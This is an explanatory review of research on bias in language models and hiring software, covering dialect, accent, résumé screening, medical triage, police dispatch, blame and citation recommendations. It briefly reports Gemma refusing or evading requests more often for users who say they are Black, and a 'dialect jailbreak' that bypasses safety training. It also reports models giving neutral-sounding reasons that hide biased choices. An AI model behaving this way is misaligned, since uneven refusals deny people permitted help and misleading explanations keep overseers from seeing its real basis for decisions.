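People seldom tell a chatbot their race, but the way they write can suggest it. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed in 2024 that models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt mentioned race, but judged speakers of African American English negatively when only the dialect suggested their race. The gap was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers had trained with human feedback. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against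 Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) extended the approach to German. It used the score from the word-list test to measure how often models assigned adjectives such as "uneducated" to a writer of dialect rather than a writer of standard German.

Haq and Saldías compared how a user's stated identity and dialect affect a model's responses. They asked two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the user claimed no identity but wrote the request in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

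Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be white. When dialect was the only cue to the user's race, the gap almost disappeared. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect bypasses safety training that explicit labels trigger.

The researchers' own counts suggest a simpler explanation, that Gemma refused less often when the prompt left out the personal introduction. Only 38 of its 1,743 refusals were outright, and the rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma evaded 630 requests from users who said they were Black, compared with 116 requests written in African American English and 95 in standard English with no stated identity. So African American English did not make Gemma more compliant than standard English did. Singaporean English may be an exception,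 with only 16 evasions. But the researchers represented each dialect with a single instruction, written with a model's help, so this difference may come from that one sentence.

Answers to dialect prompts were also slightly more negative. The probability that a classifier judged an answer negative was 0.006 higher for African American English than for the white profile, and 0.016 higher for Singaporean English. Some of these more negative answers may have served users better because they were more specific. When users stated a minority identity, the models referred vaguely to former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr.'s "legal trouble", but when users wrote in dialect, the models said that he had gone to prison for corruption.

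Comparing African American English with standard American English doesn't show whether a model is reacting to the speaker's likely race or to the dialect's low prestige. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University tried to separate these explanations by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). Speakers of both Nigerian varieties are likely to be Black, but the standard variety has more prestige. If race alone mattered, models should treat the two varieties alike.

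Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing one meaning in all four varieties. They then had ten open models judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and measured how strongly each model linked a writer with adjectives such as "reliable" or "shady". They collected more than half a million scores and found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. Orji argues that any difference between versions must come from the dialect "and nothing else", because the meaning is the same. This reasoning, which underlies paired audits, holds only if the versions also match in tone and formality, which is difficult to achieve in translation.

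When models take spoken questions, a speaker's accent is another possible source of bias. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that such models were equally polite to speakers with different accents, with 88% of comparisons of respectfulness ending in a tie. The helpfulness of their advice varied more. Answers to speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of their comparisons with answers to other speakers, although the differences were small and a statistical analysis of the rankings could not reliably separate the accents. *VIBE* (2026) found that accent affected responses to requests for advice most and reviews of job candidates least. Repeating the test with a second set of recordings ranked the models in a similar order of bias, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The second set had only 24 speakers, but the agreement suggests that the differences between models are real.

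### Do the scores predict decisions?

An association matters most if it affects what happens to people. Bai and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 complete a word list and then make a related decision. In one case, it wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and chose one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by e^0.986, or about 2.7. For example, if the odds were even at a score of 0, the probability of a discriminatory decision would rise from 50% to 73% at a score of 1.

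This evidence is weaker than it seems. GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, so its word list could have influenced the decision that followed. The decisions it was asked to make also closely resembled the associations, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Jia and colleagues found that association scores predicted choices in medical scenarios too, but they used the same kind of design. In one pair of tasks, a model first assigned words including "confident" and "submissive" to Jeffery or Anna, then decided which of the two surgeons should take the "confident" role in an operation and which the "submissive" one. The second task nearly repeats the first, and no hospital assigns surgeons this way.

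GPT-4 also showed less bias when it assessed one person at a time. When asked whether a female student should study science, it answered yes 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. It was much more likely to follow the stereotype when it had to assign one student to each subject. A score from a forced comparison may therefore predict more about a system that ranks applicants against each other than about one that rates them separately. A better test would measure a model's associations in one set of conversations and its decisions on realistic cases in another, then check whether the models with the highest association scores also produce the largest disparities.

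### Is "implicit bias" the right name?

When applied to people, "implicit" suggests something unconscious or automatic. None of these tests shows that a language model's bias is either, and Bai and colleagues say explicitly that theirs does not. They use the term to mean that associations are measured indirectly. Lee and Lai object that word lists record only a model's answers, while human implicit bias concerns how efficiently people process information. They therefore count reasoning tokens, but a model writing out its steps under no time pressure is a poor match for a person pressing keys as fast as possible.

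Knowing a stereotype is also different from acting on it. A model needs to know that people associate women with weddings to recognise the stereotype in a job advertisement or explain it to a student, so Bai and colleagues don't want every model to score zero. A list that puts Julia and Ben beside "wedding" and "office" also makes the expected answer fairly obvious, and a model may just be completing a familiar pattern. Stereotyped answers to questions like those in *ImplicitBBQ* are better evidence of a problem, because the correct answer is "unknown" and a model that follows the stereotype is making a mistake about someone.

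In an interview published by Social Science Space, Mahzarin Banaji, a psychologist who helped develop the idea of implicit bias in people, suggested the name "LLM hypocrisy" for the difference between what a model has learned and the answers it will give. The term describes this gap, but it implies an intention to deceive, which is even harder to establish in a model than an unconscious attitude. "Learned association" is more accurate for what the word lists detect, and it leaves open whether the association harms anyone. "Implicit bias" is reasonable shorthand when a model's direct answers reject a stereotype that its other outputs follow, provided that readers don't take it to mean the model has a hidden mind.

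## How large are the disparities in hiring, medicine and emergency response?

The best evidence on real decisions comes from hiring, because one software vendor let outside researchers examine its records. Most of the evidence on language models, whether in hiring, medicine or policing, comes from paired audits, which don't measure outcomes for real people.

### One vendor's four million applications

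Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants for 156 employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in that role played from how random people in its database played. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the software recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, the software rejected 41.8% of applications, which employers were then unlikely to consider further.

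Over all positions together, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But American guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. When the researchers did the same, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions. Those positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all the applications that Black applicants submitted. (These figures allow for the number of positions tested, since some gaps will look significant by chance. Without that correction, the share of positions is 17.6%.)

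Pooling can hide the problem. Suppose the software screens applicants for four jobs, and 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Three other jobs together | 180 of 300 | 180 of 300 | 1.00 |
| All four jobs | 210 of 400 | 240 of 400 | 0.88 |

The finance job receives a quarter of Black applicants' applications and fails the rule badly, but the pooled figure passes. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a different example: software favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs, so the two gaps cancel out. That can happen too, but only 0.5% of the pymetrics positions showed adverse impact against White applicants, so pooled figures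 probably hide disparities mainly because fairer jobs dilute them.

In the paper, 26% of applications from Black people were to positions with adverse impact. The summary also describes this figure as the share of Black applicants, but 30.70% of them applied to at least one such position. For Asian applicants, the figures are 14.74% of applications and 18.53% of people. If the software had recommended both groups at the rate of the most successful group in those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

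These disparities arose even though the games did not ask about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. A paired audit would not have detected them, just as it would not have detected the disparities in the hospital software.

About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this made their counts too low, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people had stated it. The rates could be wrong in either direction if people who disclosed their race played differently from those who didn't. The researchers also had no data on whether the game scores predict performance at work. An employer might be able to defend the disparity in court if they do, but otherwise the software turned people away for no good reason.

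### Rejection everywhere at once

When many employers buy software from one vendor, an applicant it scores badly may be rejected everywhere. Of the pymetrics applicants who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, and of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the figures would be about 3% (0.418⁴) and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because some jobs reject more people than others, but the actual rates were also significantly higher than the researchers' baseline, which accounts for that.

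This is partly because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against several applications. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer.

Bommasani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. The share of applicants rejected by every employer matched what independent decisions would produce. Some of those companies may also have used screening software, but probably not all from the same vendor. The economists found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. This figure can't be compared directly with the 10.62% for pymetrics, because the fictitious applicants were equally qualified by design, while the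 pymetrics applicants were real people who played the games differently.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Everyone passed at least 52 of them, but few people can apply for hundreds of jobs. In a more realistic simulation, applicants needed to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

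The philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the danger of shared algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), they argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. Suppose three candidates apply to two firms that each hire one person. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and any given candidate comes last, and so gets no job, in two of them. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 pairs of rankings, and that candidate gets no job in 12. If all rankings are equally likely, the candidate's risk of getting no job is one in three in both cases.

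A shared algorithm might still shut out a whole social group, but Hedden and Raghavan argue that this depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group loses out, while using several gives members of every group some chance. If no algorithm is that extreme, sharing one guarantees that no group is shut out entirely, while using several could still exclude a group by accident. The two authors take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm wastes information. Several independent judgements are usually better than one, and a single algorithm may keep selecting familiar kinds of candidate, leaving no evidence of how others would perform. Combining many algorithms into one could solve this, though they are unsure that it is practical.

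Their argument is a good answer to the claim that shared algorithms create unemployment. It answers the worry about repeated rejection less well, because it concerns how many people lack a job, not how long each person goes without one. If every employer ranks the same people last year after year, the same unemployment rate can mean much longer spells out of work for fewer people. The argument also doesn't address the racial disparities in the pymetrics records.

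### Which groups do language models favour?

Researchers disagree even about who benefits when language models read résumés. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington had three models rank résumés under different names. The university reported that the models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. The models never favoured Black men's names over White men's. These percentages show how often a group came out ahead, but not by how much.

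In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o score about 361,000 résumés. Women scored higher than equally qualified men, and Black men scored lower. These results match the previous study's for Black men but not for women. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that whenever a substantial bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, which conflicts with both earlier results for Black men.

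Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which convert each résumé and job description into a list of numbers and rank the résumés by how closely their lists match the job description's. The other studies tested chatbots, whose developers had trained them to avoid prejudice. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also found that LLMs slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and they suspect that post-training overcorrected an older bias. This remains a hypothesis because none of these studies tested the same chatbot before and after post-training.

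*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested how much the choice of model matters by copying the design of Kline's experiment and giving 14 LLMs the same 24,024 pairs of applicants. The applicants in each pair differed only in having a distinctively Black or White name, and each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, answered yes for White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 models released since, nine favoured Black applicants, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap on either race or gender.

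The apparent reversal between generations is based on only one older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its results differ between studies. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men, whereas An and colleagues report that the models they tested, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, generally favoured women. The way researchers ask the question must also matter.

Karvonen and Marks gave models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a résumé and an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, even though the models were still instructed not to discriminate. Even without names as a cue, the models responded differently to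 candidates in alumni networks at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, than to candidates in those at Georgetown or Emory. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they gave neutral-sounding justifications that did not reveal the bias.

The direction of the disparity can also depend on which outcome researchers measure. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five LLMs estimate a salary, playing either an ordinary recruiter or a senior one. The male version got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. However, the versions differed in their descriptions as well as in name and pronoun, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and identical descriptions, a male name,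 title and pronoun still raised the estimate in three of four models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing the senior recruiter. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

| Study | Models | Task | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | three embedding models | rank résumés for a job | White applicants; women rarely |
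| An and colleagues | chatbots, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | score a résumé | women; Black men did worse |
| Karvonen and Marks | chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet | decide on an interview, given company details | Black applicants and women |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | decide on a phone interview | White applicants and men |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 newer chatbots | decide on a phone interview | Black applicants and women, or nobody |
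| Keita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral | estimate a salary | men |

A model could therefore invite more women to interview and still suggest paying them less.

Experiments with human employers give a rough benchmark for the size of these gaps. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, employers called back applicants with White-sounding names about 3.2 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. In Kline's later experiment, the gap within companies was 1.6 points. The same gap in points is a larger relative disadvantage when callback rates are low. Employers in the first experiment called back only about 6.5% of Black applicants, so the impact ratio was roughly 0.67. Callback rates in the later experiment were 23 to 25%, so the ratio was about 0.93. Most of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found are about as large in points as the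 human ones or smaller, but for newer models they are in the opposite direction. These gaps are still unequal treatment, since the paired applicants had the same qualifications.

### Patients with the same symptoms

In medicine, a model can do harm by recommending too much care as well as too little. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's identity, and collected 1.7 million answers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. They also recommended more advanced imaging for patients with high incomes.

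A smaller study that Omar also worked on found the same tendency but much smaller effects. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, gave ten LLMs 100 invented cases of digestive illness. Compared with patients whose identity was not stated, the odds of a mental health referral were 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women, 1.49 times as high for people on low incomes and 1.63 times as high for Black patients without housing. If 20% of the comparison patients were referred, odds 1.5 times as high would mean a referral rate of about 27%. A referral might help someone under strain, but it might also lead a doctor to treat a bowel disease as a psychological problem. The study did not examine the effects of such referrals.

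A patient's identity can also change the diagnosis. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), three Chinese LLMs diagnosed 19 standard cases while the researchers varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. In 11 cases, at least one of these changes affected how high the models ranked the diagnosis that experts considered most likely. Insured patients consistently got better diagnoses, but the effects of the other characteristics had no consistent direction. Averaging over cases would hide such errors, because a woman might get a worse diagnosis for chest pain and a better one for a headache.

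In emergency triage, moving one patient up the queue moves another down. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, took the records of 205 real emergency patients and made a version of each record for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Seven older LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, then assigned each version an urgency level from 1 (immediate, life-saving care) to 5 (not urgent).

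Five of the seven models showed a significant difference by sex, race or the two combined. The most striking difference was in GPT-4o mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05 for the same symptoms. According to the paper, every model gave White men the lowest priority, but its averages show this in only three of the seven, including one tie. GPT-4o, for instance, gave American Indian patients the lowest priority. These preferences are mostly the opposite of the disparities documented in human health care. Lee and colleagues suggest post-training as a possible cause.

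Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the differences. For GPT-4o mini, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and White men fell from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level. Racial differences remained significant in both GPT-4o models, however. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini showed no significant bias, but neither did Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not a reasoning model.

The researchers did not test whether the nurses who first assessed these patients were biased, so the results can't show whether an LLM would make triage fairer. They also assumed that race and sex should never affect urgency. The official triage guidelines contain no rules based on either, but sex can sometimes be medically relevant. The study of hospital software by Obermeyer and colleagues remains better evidence of harm, because that software had already influenced the care of real patients.

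### Police calls

Police dispatchers often have only a caller's description from which to judge how urgently to send officers. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 15 emergency calls and translated them into Mandarin. Eleven LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the urgency of each version 30 times in each language on a five-level scale, for a total of 19,800 ratings.

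Changing a person's identity affected the ratings mainly when the call was ambiguous. In six of the calls, violence was clearly under way, as in a stabbing or a hostage-taking, and the change moved the ratings by an average of only 0.015 of a level. The other nine were ambiguous, such as a man loitering near a monument or a bag left at a station, and the average shift was 0.207. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from these nine calls.

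The models' ratings often contradicted the stereotype. When a man who left his bag at a subway station had a Muslim name or Islamic dress, the models rated the call 0.385 levels more urgent in English. But when a man with the same markers stood near a monument, Claude rated the call 1.67 levels less urgent in English and two levels less urgent in Mandarin. When a caller said that the man following them home was Black, the average rating fell by 0.22 levels in English. A lower rating might spare an innocent man a police stop but might also delay help for a frightened caller.

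The effects also varied by language. Changing someone's gender moved ratings about twice as much in Mandarin as in English, while mentioning race moved them about twice as much in English as in Mandarin. An audit in only one language could therefore underestimate an effect by half.

The race test, though, has no version in which the caller describes a White man. It compares a suspect described as a Black man with one whose race the caller doesn't mention, so the change could come from the suspect's race or from having any racial description at all. The 30 readings of each call also used only ten combinations of greeting and closing words, so they don't show what would happen if the caller described the incident differently.

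Human dispatchers have trouble with the same kinds of call. Guey and colleagues cite an analysis of 515,155 calls to police, in which dispatchers correctly classified 93% of incidents in progress but only 83% of the others. The analysis measured accuracy, not bias, so it doesn't show whether a caller's description of race or religion sways people or models more easily.

### Blaming men and women for the same act

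In the dispatch audit, the models treated a call about being followed home as more urgent when the caller was a woman. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of advice, found a related asymmetry in how models assign blame. The researchers created GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 stories in which the narrator admits to doing something wrong, such as diverting shared money, and asks whether it was reasonable. Each story has one version narrated by a man and one by a woman. The researchers gave both versions to ten LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used Gemini 3 Pro to analyse all the replies.

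In stories about couples, the replies put all the blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women. GPT-5.4 did so 90.2% of the time for men and 67.9% for women. The replies also used more words of condemnation for men, and offered more sympathy and explanation for women. In stories about public disputes, such as stealing credit at work, the gap in full blame was 6 points on average and under 3 points for GPT-5.4.

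The smaller figure is the better estimate of bias against male wrongdoers, because in the public disputes only the narrator's gender changed. In the stories about couples, the researchers also changed the partner's gender, so a man always wronged a woman and a woman always wronged a man. The models may be reacting partly to the victim's gender, as GPT-4 seemed to do in Fulgu and Capraro's experiments. Repeating the stories with same-sex couples would help separate the effect of the victim's gender from that of the wrongdoer's.

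The measurements seem fairly reliable. When GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini 3 Pro as the analyst, the direction of the gap stayed the same in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people who did not know the narrators' genders also judged which reply in each of 200 pairs blamed the narrator more, and their majority judgment matched the model's 78% of the time. Si and colleagues did not ask people to answer the stories, so the models' gap cannot be compared with a human one.

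As in the dispatch audit, the gap tended to be smaller when the facts were more serious. In tests of several versions of the Qwen model, longer reasoning left the differences between men and women about the same and sometimes widened them.

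## Do AI search tools favour some authors' papers over others?

Many researchers now look for papers by asking an AI search tool a question instead of typing keywords into a database. If the tool favours some authors' papers, it skews which papers a study cites, and perhaps what the study concludes.

A typical tool searches a bibliographic database for candidate papers, then uses an LLM to rank them and recommend one or more, with a short explanation. According to *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026), tools such as Perplexity and Elicit rank papers by title, abstract and metadata, not by the full text. The metadata can include the authors' names and employers, the venue (the journal or conference that published the paper) and the citation count.

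These details can affect the search as well as the ranking. Petiska (2023) notes in *ChatGPT cites the most-cited articles and journals* that Google Scholar prioritises highly cited articles. A tool that searches in the same way may therefore never show its LLM a little-cited paper. An LLM that answers without searching relies only on its training data, where famous papers appear most often.

### Cumulative advantage

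In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how well-known scientists get more credit than obscure ones for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have are given more. Derek de Solla Price later turned the idea into a mathematical model in which papers gain new citations in proportion to those they already have.

Suppose two equally good papers come out on the same day, and each later author cites one of them with a probability proportional to its citations plus one. The first of them to cite picks at random. The paper that gets that citation is now twice as likely as the other to get the next one, and on average it will end up with two thirds of the total. If authors instead followed a search tool that always recommended the more cited paper, that paper would get every later citation.

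An AI search tool that ranks papers by citations can reproduce existing gaps in who gets cited, even without any information about an author's gender or country. Jiangen He (2026), in *Who Gets Cited?*, cites research showing that women's publications receive fewer citations than men's, partly because men cite themselves more and because authors tend to cite others of their own gender. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, cite evidence that scholars in developing countries receive fewer citations than scholars in developed countries who do similar research.

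### The same abstracts with different prestige

Jinadu and colleagues ran a kind of paired audit on papers. They wrote 250 questions on 25 computer science topics, gave eight LLMs ten candidate papers for each question, and asked each to pick the best one. Five of the LLMs were small open models. The other three were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers then asked again with the same titles and abstracts but different venues, citation counts and author profiles. In the swap test, they exchanged these details between prestigious and obscure papers. In the boost test, they gave mid-tier papers elite details. The recommendation changed in 39.2% of comparisons in the swap test and 21.7% in the boost test. Swapping changed between 22% and 27% of the commercial models' recommendations, compared with 33% to 63% for the open models.

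Both headline figures probably overstate the effect of prestige, because an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt and the researchers did not repeat unchanged prompts to see how often that happened. The share of recommendations that went to each tier of paper gives a safer estimate, because random variation should leave those shares about the same.

| Paper's real tier | Top | Middle | Low | Emerging (2024–2026) |
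|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of candidates | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of recommendations with real details | 52.1% | 20.8% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| Share of recommendations after swap | 32.5% | 29.0% | 20.2% | 18.3% |
| Share of recommendations after boost | 49.1% | 22.8% | 12.0% | 16.1% |

Top-tier papers lost 19.6 points in the swap test, so the new details must have changed at least about 20 in every 100 recommendations. The same reasoning gives a minimum of only 3 in 100 for the boost test. The true effects are between these minimums and the headline figures.

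The changes favoured prestige less consistently than the paper's title suggests. In the boost test, 68.2% of the changed recommendations moved to a paper with more prestigious details, compared with about half expected from random switching. In the swap test, only 40.9% did. The researchers think that swapping scrambled the whole list and scattered the models' choices. The swap test is therefore good evidence that the details affect recommendations, but the evidence that models favour prestige itself comes mostly from the boost test.

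A separate experiment estimated which details count most. Three of the small open models chose among ten candidates that had the same title and abstract and differed only in their metadata. The researchers scaled the resulting weights to add up to 1:

- venue, 0.35
- the authors' median h-index, 0.29 (an author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each)
- the highest h-index among the authors, 0.19
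- the paper's own citations, 0.14
- the authors' institutions, 0.03

The near-zero weight for institutions is surprising, since other researchers have found that affiliation sways AI peer reviewers. A famous university may still bring an advantage, because the weight is what remains after accounting for the other four details, and authors at famous universities may do better on those too. The weights are also only relative, and all five details together predicted the models' choices poorly, even though nothing else about the papers differed. The experiment didn't include the commercial models.

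Telling the LLMs to ignore prestige changed their explanations more than their choices.

| Instruction | Explanations that mention authority | Recommendations changed by the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild: ignore fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strict: also ignore venues, and judge only the abstract | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The overall figure of 39.2% is an average over these three instructions. The mild one left out venue, the detail with the largest weight, which may be why it had so little effect. In the three commercial models, it raised the share of changed recommendations by 2 to 5 points. Jinadu and colleagues compare the difference between a tool's explanations and its choices to implicit bias. This difference may be smaller than it looks, since some of the remaining changes are probably random and no instruction about prestige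 would remove those. But anyone who checks a tool by reading its explanations will miss much of the effect of prestige on its choices.

### Male and female names

Jiangen He tested the effect of authors' names alone, using 660 articles, 30 from each of 22 fields. Each LLM saw an article's title and abstract, along with 20, 30 or 48 works that the article cited, and had to pick the ten most relevant. Invented English names replaced the real authors' names, and each work appeared with all-male names in some runs and all-female names in others.

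If m is the rate at which a model picked papers with male names and f the rate for female names, the study's index of bias is

(m − f) / (m + f).

GPT-4o scored 0.042 when the study compared men in the minority with women in the minority. That makes m/f 1.042/0.958, so the model picked papers with male names about 9% more often. In a pool where it picked a paper by women 32 times in 100, it would pick the same paper by men about 35 times. The table shows the other scores converted in the same way.

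| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in minority, women in minority | +9% | +4% | 0% | −2% |
| Men in majority, women in majority | +2% | +1% | 0% | 0% |
| Men in majority, women in minority | +6% | +2% | +4% | +3% |
| Men in minority, women in majority | +4% | +2% | −4% | −6% |

GPT-4o favoured male names in every comparison. The two Claude models tended to favour whichever gender was more common in the pool. Most of GPT-4o mini's differences were not statistically significant. All four models are now out of date.

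No model showed a significant difference when the pool held equal numbers of male-authored and female-authored papers. The abstract makes a stronger claim, of "a persistent preference for male-authored references", and omits that only GPT-4o showed one consistently and that it disappeared in balanced pools. A general preference for men should have appeared in those pools too. The effect seems to depend on the mix of names, and the study doesn't explain why.

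The result still matters because real pools of papers are rarely balanced. In a field where men write most of the papers, a tool that favours the majority also favours men. GPT-4o's preference was smaller in the social sciences (about 5% in the minority comparison) than in the natural sciences (about 11%).

### Hiding the details

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* that LLMs still favour some papers over others when names, venues and citation counts are removed. They took 120 real papers on one machine learning topic, kept the titles and abstracts, replaced the authors with invented ones, shuffled the years and hid all other details. Each of eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was given 120 random sets of 30 papers and could cite at most ten from each set.

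The most-cited tenth of the papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model, compared with the 15.6% expected if the models had picked at random. Between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers got no citations, although each model was given every paper about 30 times. Models from different companies largely cited the same papers most often, so using several tools gives a researcher less variety than they might expect. Even the best mixture of the eleven models kept 55% of the excess concentration.

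Eight human experts worked through 53 of the same sets, and their choices were spread about as evenly as random ones. That comparison is somewhat weak because one person did most of the sets. It also doesn't show that the models chose badly, since some papers may deserve more citations than others. The models may have recognised well-known papers from their titles, or they may favour the same style of abstract when choosing what to cite. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

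### References and names from memory

The skew towards highly cited work is far larger when an LLM writes references from memory. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to suggest works for the citations in the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers. About 64% of its suggestions existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the works the papers originally cited.

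*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), a larger study covering many fields, had GPT-4o write 274,951 references for 10,000 papers. Around 43% of the references matched a real work. Of those, about 90% were among the 10% most cited in their field and year, and more than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share in the papers' own reference lists.

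Some of this gap could come from how the researchers counted. A model is more likely to get an obscure paper's details wrong, and the comparison excludes garbled references. To check, the researchers compared GPT-4o's real references with an equal number of the most cited works in each paper's reference list, and the gap remained. GPT-4o did produce fewer references to the authors' own earlier work, which might slightly reduce the advantage men get from citing themselves.

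LLMs also give more accurate information about some researchers than others. Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, asked three LLMs to list the coauthors of 1,596 researchers from ten fields and eight world regions, without searching the web. They scored each answer by the share of the real coauthors' surnames it contained. Scores were about twice as high for highly cited researchers as for less cited ones, probably because reference lists in the training text repeat the names of highly cited authors and their collaborators thousands of times.

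The gap was not significant, however, in clinical medicine, in Sub-Saharan Africa for DeepSeek R1 or in North Africa for Mixtral 8x7B. Kalhor and Mashhadi suggest that the training data may be more balanced in these areas. But the lack of a gap can also occur when a model recalls hardly any researchers from a region, whether famous or obscure.

Studies that asked AI models to recommend experts instead of papers have reached conflicting results. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models to recommend physicists. The models favoured senior and highly cited scholars, reproduced the field's male majority, and named too few Asian scientists and too many White ones. Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI. They found no significant difference in gender, race or country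 between the answers and a list based on citations and expert judgement. The models named somewhat more scholars from developing countries than the list did, but that difference was not significant either. If it held up, it would narrow a gap in human assessments.

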